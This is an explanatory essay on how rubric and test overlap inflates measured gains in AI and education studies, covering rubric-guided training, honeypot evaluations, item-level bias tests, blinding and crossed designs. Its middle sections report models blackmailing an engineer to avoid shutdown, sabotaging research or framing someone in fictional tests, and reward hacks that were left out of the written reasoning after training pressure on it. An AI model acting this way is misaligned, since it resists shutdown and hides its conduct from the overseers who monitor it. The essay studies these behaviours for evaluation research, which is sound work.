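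The rubric supplied 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward. The rest came from an automatic score based mainly on whether the search found passages containing the answer. The control model was trained the same way but with only the automatic score, so any difference from the control comes from the rubric.

Bansal and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 questions. The search returned a passage containing the answer in its top three results for 71.9% of questions with queries from the control model, and for 73.6% to 74.0% with queries from the rubric-trained models. This measure is much harder to inflate than a judge's score, because a query can't get better search results just by looking specific.

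Another model then wrote answers from the search results, and two judges that were not used in training rated those answers without the rubric. The average rating rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both judges rated the answers higher at all three rubric weights, so a lucky training run is a less likely explanation.

These gains are small, and the abstract makes them look larger. It reports improvements of up to 6% over "sparse-reward baselines", which are models trained with cruder rewards. Those models found the answer for about 68% of questions, while searching with the user's original wording found it for 71.9%. The improvement over the original wording is about two points. The test questions were general ones that people had typed into Google, although the method is intended for finance.

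The task gave the model few ways to raise its score without writing better queries. Queries longer than 240 characters lost marks, so padding them with extra terms soon stopped helping. At least 55% of the reward came from the automatic score, so a query that the judge rated highly but that found nothing would still score badly.

### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

Anthropic faced the same measurement problem when it tried to train its models not to blackmail people. In 2025, its researchers found that models from several companies sometimes took seriously unethical actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. A test that offers the model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal is called a honeypot. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what reduced the behavior and whether the improvement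 held on other tests.

Kutasov and colleagues' main score is the average rate of misbehavior on three honeypots, which tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers first tried training it on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude generate the scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This training lowered the rate only to 15%.

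They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, and removed the instruction before training. The best version of the instruction encouraged the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and respect established rules. The assistant resisted the temptation in these examples, as it had in the earlier ones, but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

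Training on scenarios close to the test almost eliminated misbehavior on the honeypots, but it did not reduce misbehavior on held-out audits, which are automated checks for a wider range of faults. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it lowers the score that would have revealed a problem without doing much to fix the problem.

In a third, quite different set of training examples, a user describes an ethical dilemma of their own and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant replies thoughtfully, in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) matched the honeypot result from training on 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. The model trained on advice also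 did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment.

As with Daisy Quest, the same test was fairer in one comparison than in the other. The two models had about the same honeypot score, but the advice model's score is better evidence that its gains hold on other tests, because the other model had practised on near-copies of the honeypot test. The advice model had only discussed other people's dilemmas in conversation, while in the test it faced a dilemma of its own and had tools to act with.

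Even for the advice model, the honeypots were not fully independent of its training. The process that generated the dilemmas began with a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers: a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers also compared many versions of the training data by honeypot score, which could favor versions that happened to suit those three scenarios. This is less of a problem for the broader assessment, although Anthropic wrote that too.

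Most of the benefit seems to have come from the quality of the advice. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues kept the same user dilemmas but skipped that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of honeypot runs instead of about 1%.

Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypot-like scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence.

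### Reciting the constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. This training could have taught the models to recite the constitution without changing how they act. Bell and colleagues similarly worried that models trained on Reflect's revised answers might have learned to mention principles by name.

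To check, Kutasov and colleagues gave a series of experimental models three tests: factual questions about the constitution, open-ended questions about the model's values and beliefs, and the blackmail honeypot. The factual test is the closest to a measure of adherence, since a model that had absorbed the documents would pass it regardless of how it behaved. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to give better open-ended answers and to blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content.

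The correlation between knowing the constitution and behaving better can't show that the knowledge caused the behavior. The models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and a larger or better set might improve recall and behavior independently. Kutasov and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning raised factual recall without raising scores on the open-ended questions, and they don't fully understand why.

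Comparing models trained with and without the documents gives firmer evidence. Training on a large set of documents that emphasized stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't directly discuss the honeypot scenarios, and the stories were not written about blackmail, so reciting the training material can't explain the drop. The comparison does not show which part of the material helped, and Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories in which an AI is kind and ethical might have worked as well.

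Models also answered the open-ended questions differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can answer a question about Claude from what it has read about Claude, so a test that used only the "Claude" wording would partly measure knowledge of a character.

### Training that put pressure on the written reasoning

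Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of reward hacking (earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

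During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in step with those features, so that every 100 hacks became 126, the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. In that case, a researcher who counted hacking-related words would have reported a large improvement even though hacking became more common.

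The vocabulary count probably failed as a measure of behavior because the training had acted directly on the reasoning that contained those words. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google treats this as evidence that training directly on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

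## Whether adherence and quality can be separated

Slavin and Madden propose reporting treatment-inherent measures separately as an alternative to excluding them. This works only if researchers can tell which part of a gain came from adherence and which from quality. If so, they can keep the adherence items in the rubric and show readers what those items contributed. Otherwise, they have to drop the items or write a new rubric.

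In the invented study, adherence looks easy to separate from quality because three rubric items repeat the prompt. It is harder when an item measures both, or when the researchers used the rubric to develop the treatment.

### Comparing the items with one another

A total score does not show which items changed, so it cannot alone distinguish an effect that varies by pupil from one that varies by item. *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, by Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, describes a second-grade reading program whose effect seemed to depend on how well pupils had read at the start. The data on individual items showed that the effect varied instead with how easy the question was.

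Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, use item-level data to check whether an effect depends on a few unusual items. Their model assumes that one underlying ability drives the answers to every item. If a treatment works only by raising that ability, it should shift all the items equally on a common scale. They calculate the shift for each item as

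item effect = (b in the treated group − b in the control group) / a

where b is how easy the item is for that group and a is how strongly success on it depends on the ability. Psychometricians call a departure from the common shift differential item functioning. It means that the treatment affects the item by some route other than the ability, such as having shown pupils the question.

The ordinary estimate of the treatment's effect is the plain average of the item effects. The robust estimate is a weighted average, and its calculation starts from a provisional value. An item whose effect is a distance u from that value gets a weight proportional to (1 − (u/k)²)², where k is about the largest distance that sampling error would explain. Items further than k from the value get no weight. The new average then replaces the provisional value, and the calculation repeats until the result settles.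 Halpin and Gilbert then test whether the ordinary and robust estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

In the invented study, the pass rate rises by 90 points on the three adherence items and stays the same on the other seven. The ordinary average is a rise of 27 points, while the robust estimate is zero because it gives the adherence items no weight. These figures are in percentage points, which are simpler here than the model's own scale.

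### What the school trials showed

Halpin and Gilbert applied the test to 34 datasets from 22 randomized trials of educational programs in 13 countries. The two estimates differed significantly in eight datasets, three of them from a single study. At least a tenth of the items got no weight in 13 datasets, while every item kept some weight in 11. Datasets with larger reported effects tended to have more discounted items (correlation of 0.63).

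In this sample, effects on researcher-made tests were 0.30 standard deviations larger than effects on independent ones. Adjusting for the difference between the ordinary and robust estimates reduced that gap to about 0.16, which was no longer statistically significant. The calculation itself may have produced some of the reduction, because Halpin and Gilbert derived the adjusting variable partly from the effects they were trying to explain. Only 11 of the outcomes were measured with independent tests, and about half of those came from one study. A project summary by Halpin, *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, attributes more of the gap, 68%, to item-level bias. In its example, an effect of 0.157 falls to 0.055 when the outlying items are discounted.

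Gilbert and Soland looked at how much the item effects within each test varied around their average. This spread was about twice as large on researcher-made tests as on independent ones, and tests with a larger spread tended to show larger effects. In an earlier version of the analysis, with 45 outcomes, adjusting for the spread reduced the gap between the two kinds of test from 0.24 to 0.15. In the 2026 version, with 54 outcomes, it reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12.

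These analyses use some of the same public data, yet they explain anywhere from about 15% to 68% of the gap. Item-level data can show that a particular result depends on a few items, but nobody has a stable estimate of how much of the general gap such items cause. Part of the rest could come from overlap that raises every item about equally, which a comparison between items can't detect.

An item may show an unusually large effect without overlapping with the treatment. In one vocabulary trial that Gilbert and Soland describe, the word "settle" had an effect of more than three standard deviations, compared with an average of about 0.5, though the program reportedly hadn't taught it directly.

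### When the robust estimate goes wrong

The robust estimate tends toward the most common item effect, so it can fail when many items overlap with the treatment. In Halpin and Gilbert's simulations, with 16 items and 500 people in each group, it was much less biased than the ordinary average until about half the items were affected. Beyond that point, it generally moved toward the effect on those items and gave less weight to the unaffected ones.

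Suppose six of the ten items in the invented rubric repeated the prompt. The ordinary average would be 54 points and the robust estimate 90. The test would correctly detect a discrepancy, but a researcher who trusted the robust estimate would conclude that the rubric had understated the benefit. If all ten items repeated the prompt, both estimates would be 90 and the test would detect no discrepancy. This failure is probably more likely with prompts than with school programs, because a model told to do six things will often do all six, which gives the adherence items nearly the same effect.

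The robust estimate can also discard a real improvement. If reasoning from a framework made the model much better at considering everyone with a stake in the dilemma, the pass rate on that item might rise from 60% to 95% while the other six quality items stayed the same. The average quality score would rise by five points, but the robust estimate for those seven items would be zero. Halpin and Gilbert accept that uneven effects can be informative, and mention antidepressant research in which most of the effect on depression questionnaires came from items about mood, not physical symptoms such as appetite.

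The method also needs a lot of data. Halpin and Gilbert kept only datasets with more than 500 people and roughly ten or more items. The invented study has ten items but only 400 answers. More answers would be easy to generate, but every answer must be scored on the same items, and many AI rubrics have different criteria for each question.

A researcher can find three items that repeat the prompt by reading them, so the test is more useful for checking the remaining items for overlap that nobody noticed. Halpin's open-source package robustDIF does the calculations.

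### Why blinding is not enough

Another common precaution is to hide from the judge which condition produced each answer. This prevents the judge from favoring answers because they came from the treated group, but it doesn't change what the rubric rewards. A study of an AI system for consultations about hearing problems illustrates this.

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 practise on 73 cases with a simulated patient. After each consultation, an automated evaluator scored the transcript on a 21-item rubric covering history-taking, communication, diagnosis and management, and drew lessons from the scores. The system turned these lessons into written rules. The team froze the resulting playbook of 19 rules before testing.

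The AI and 17 practising audiologists then handled 58 new cases with the same simulated patient. Four audiologists used the same 21-item rubric to rate the transcripts, without knowing which came from the AI. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, averaging 4.30 out of 5 against 2.96 for the humans, an effect size of 1.84. It did significantly better on every item except avoiding invented information.

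Li and colleagues acknowledge the circularity of using one rubric to guide the system's development and to structure its evaluation. They write that blinding "does not by itself resolve it" because the raters used the same rubric. Some rules closely match particular rubric items. For example, rule 0009 corresponds to an item on checking the patient's understanding, and rule 0040 to one on validating emotions.

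They also note that the AI's advantage was broad, at 0.90 to 1.92 points on every item with a graded scale. This could mean that the AI was a better audiologist or that it was developed against every item in the rubric. Halpin and Gilbert's test could not distinguish these explanations, because no items were kept out of development to serve as a baseline.

In another experiment, GPT-5 without the playbook already scored about 4.5 out of 5 for interpreting test results and for coherent clinical reasoning. Adding the playbook raised scores most for exploring the patient's ideas and concerns (by 1.80 points) and gathering information (by 1.28). These scores can't show how much of the advantage over humans came from the playbook, because the team had not calibrated the automated evaluator that assigned them against human raters. The evaluator gave the full system only about 3.0 for communication,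 while the human raters gave it 4.23 on a similar set of cases.

Much of the improvement may be real, because patients benefit when somebody checks that they have understood, whether or not a rubric requires it. Both raters failed the human audiologist in 17 consultations, and the AI in one, on whether the patient was referred with appropriate urgency.

But some of the rules suit the test better than they would suit a clinic. Several ration turns to fit the simulator's limit of 30. Another forbids urgent escalation if a specialist has already assessed a new or sudden symptom, with no exception for new warning signs. Li and colleagues say that clinicians would have to revise this rule before anyone used the system with patients. They identified the danger by reading the rules, not from the scores. Each case also came with a recorded diagnosis, so counting correct diagnoses could have provided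 an outcome less dependent on the rubric.

### What judges do with extra information

Blinding is still worthwhile, because extra information can change how a judge rates an identical answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had a model answer a question, read the views of six named people, and answer again. The views were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. AI judges then rated the final answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the views and once with them.

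Seeing the six people's views affected different judges' ratings in opposite ways. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma, Llama and two OpenAI models did the reverse, and Qwen's ratings hardly changed. Showing the judge in the invented study the paragraph about ethical frameworks could similarly raise or lower the treated group's score, depending on the judge.

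Hiding the six views did not make the ratings accurate. The four open-weight judges agreed only weakly about the same answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Guerra and colleagues also had them rate answers known to be right or wrong. Without an answer key, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a difference of 1.59 points, compared with 3.30 when they had the key.

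The second task was much easier, because the right answer was the one in the key. The four judges were also small models, and stronger ones would probably do better. Even so, a judge can be blind to the condition and still be poor at recognising quality. Education researchers have also debated how much blinding explains. Simpson (2018), in *Unmasking the unasked*, disputes that blinding explains why a program had very different effects on two outcomes.

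### A crossed design

If two treatments each have their own rubric, a researcher can score both treatments on both rubrics and on a neutral one. Suppose treatment A tells the model to reason from utilitarianism, and treatment B tells it to reason from duties. The designers of each treatment have written its rubric, and someone who has seen neither prompt writes the neutral one. These are invented average scores.

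| Treatment | A's rubric | B's rubric | Neutral rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 58 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 78 | 65 |

Each team could use its own rubric to report a 20-point win over the other. The treatments tie on the neutral rubric, which suggests that each gains about 20 points from its own.

The neutral rubric is essential to that conclusion. Let t be A's real advantage over B, and let hA and hB be the points that each treatment gains from its own rubric. If the real advantage is worth the same number of points on every rubric, then

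A's rubric: t + hA = 80 − 60 = 20

B's rubric: −t + hB = 78 − 58 = 20

Adding the two equations gives hA + hB = 40, whatever t is. The treatments therefore gain a total of 40 points from their own rubrics, but the two equations alone don't determine how many points each one gains. If A were really 10 points better, for example, A would gain 10 points from its own rubric and B would gain 30 from its own. The neutral rubric gives t = 0, so each treatment gains 20.

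That zero is an estimate. With 200 answers per treatment and a standard deviation of 13.5 points, the neutral comparison is uncertain by about 2.6 points in either direction, which makes the division of the 40 points uncertain by the same amount.

To tell whether either prompt works, the researcher also needs a control group with neither prompt. If the control group also scored 65 on the neutral rubric, there would be no sign that either prompt had helped. If it scored 55, both prompts would seem to have improved the advice.

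The design takes little work because the judge can score the same answers on all three rubrics, but someone has to write the neutral one. If that rubric's author also gives points for naming an ethical theory, both treatments will gain equally and comparing them won't reveal the overlap. The neutral rubric could also leave out something valuable. If A's advice covers consequences more thoroughly and the neutral rubric doesn't score them, some of A's 20 points reflect a real strength.

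### A procedure for a single treatment

Most studies have only one treatment and one rubric. A researcher can still separate much of the adherence from the quality by taking five steps, though each step has a drawback or misses something.

The researcher should start by labelling every criterion as adherence, quality or doubtful before seeing any results, so that how an item turns out can't affect its label. It helps to ask whether a good adviser who had never read the added paragraph would have a reason to meet the criterion. Two people should label the criteria separately, and preferably neither should have a stake in the result. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators for a similar problem, deciding which edits to a scientific claim would make it overstated, and set a minimum level of agreement in advance. People can label only the overlap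 they notice, so an item-level check of the quality criteria is worth adding if there is enough data.

Next, the researcher should plan to report adherence and quality separately, and to give the quality score both with and without the doubtful items. Gilbert and Soland ask researchers to publish item-level data, or at least the treatment's effect on each item and its uncertainty. They cite a review of 112 trial outcomes, of which 72% were scored as a simple sum of the items and only 7% were tested for whether the items measured a single thing. For the invented study, the item results would fit in a ten-row table. Separate scores are less precise, since each rests on fewer items. Separate reporting also can't stop a judge from marking the advice more generously after reading a fluent statement of principle.

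The third step is to tell the control model how its answers will be graded. In the invented study, both prompts could list the seven quality criteria, so that neither group would gain an advantage from knowing them. Knowing the criteria can make a very large difference, as it did when GPT-4.1 Mini received Bell and colleagues' constitution.

If the control prompt also included the three adherence items, it would be almost the same as the treatment, and the comparison could miss a real benefit of reasoning from a theory. Even listing only the quality criteria could hide a benefit, because if the list raised the pass rate to 95% in both groups, the treatment would have little room to improve the score. The researcher should therefore keep a second control group that doesn't receive the grading standard. That group shows what adding the paragraph to an ordinary prompt would do, and the Daisy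 Quest trial showed that a second comparison group can reverse the apparent result.

Before the judge scores quality, an editor should rewrite the answers from both groups to remove theory names, stock phrases and distinctive headings. If only one group's answers are rewritten, the editing itself will reveal the condition. The researcher can test the editing by having someone guess which group each answer came from. If the groups are the same size and the editing worked, only about half the guesses should be right.

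Surface cues are hard to eliminate. Chen and colleagues found that rules based only on surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections of labelled answers. Removing one cue can also create another. In RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, the designers controlled for length by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, so always choosing the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of the pairs.

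Editing out the vocabulary may also remove part of the argument, and an AI judge may not detect the loss. Chen and colleagues tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit changed only the wording, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit changed the claim enough to change the correct verdict, they changed theirs 31.9% of the time. If the edited answers from both groups get similar quality scores, the advice may be equally good, or the judge may have failed to detect a difference.

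Finally, the researcher should add an outcome that played no part in designing the prompt or the rubric. For moral advice, this could be whether the model treats similar dilemmas alike, or which of two answers experienced advisers would rather give. Advisers may disagree, as AI judges did about the trained model's science answers when they had no rubric. A consistency test is narrower, because a model could pass it and still give unkind or impractical advice.

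Guerra and colleagues also recommend testing the judge on items of known quality. The researcher in the invented study could write 20 bad answers that name a framework but get the facts of the dilemma wrong, and 20 sound answers that name no framework. If the judge gave both sets similar marks for quality, the researcher could put very little trust in its scores for the real answers. Writing these answers takes skill and time, and a judge that can separate obvious cases may still miss smaller differences.

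A held-out outcome also loses its value with repeated use. If the researcher keeps revising the paragraph until the model does well on the pairs of similar dilemmas, those pairs become part of developing the paragraph, just as the 21-item rubric became part of developing the AI audiologist.
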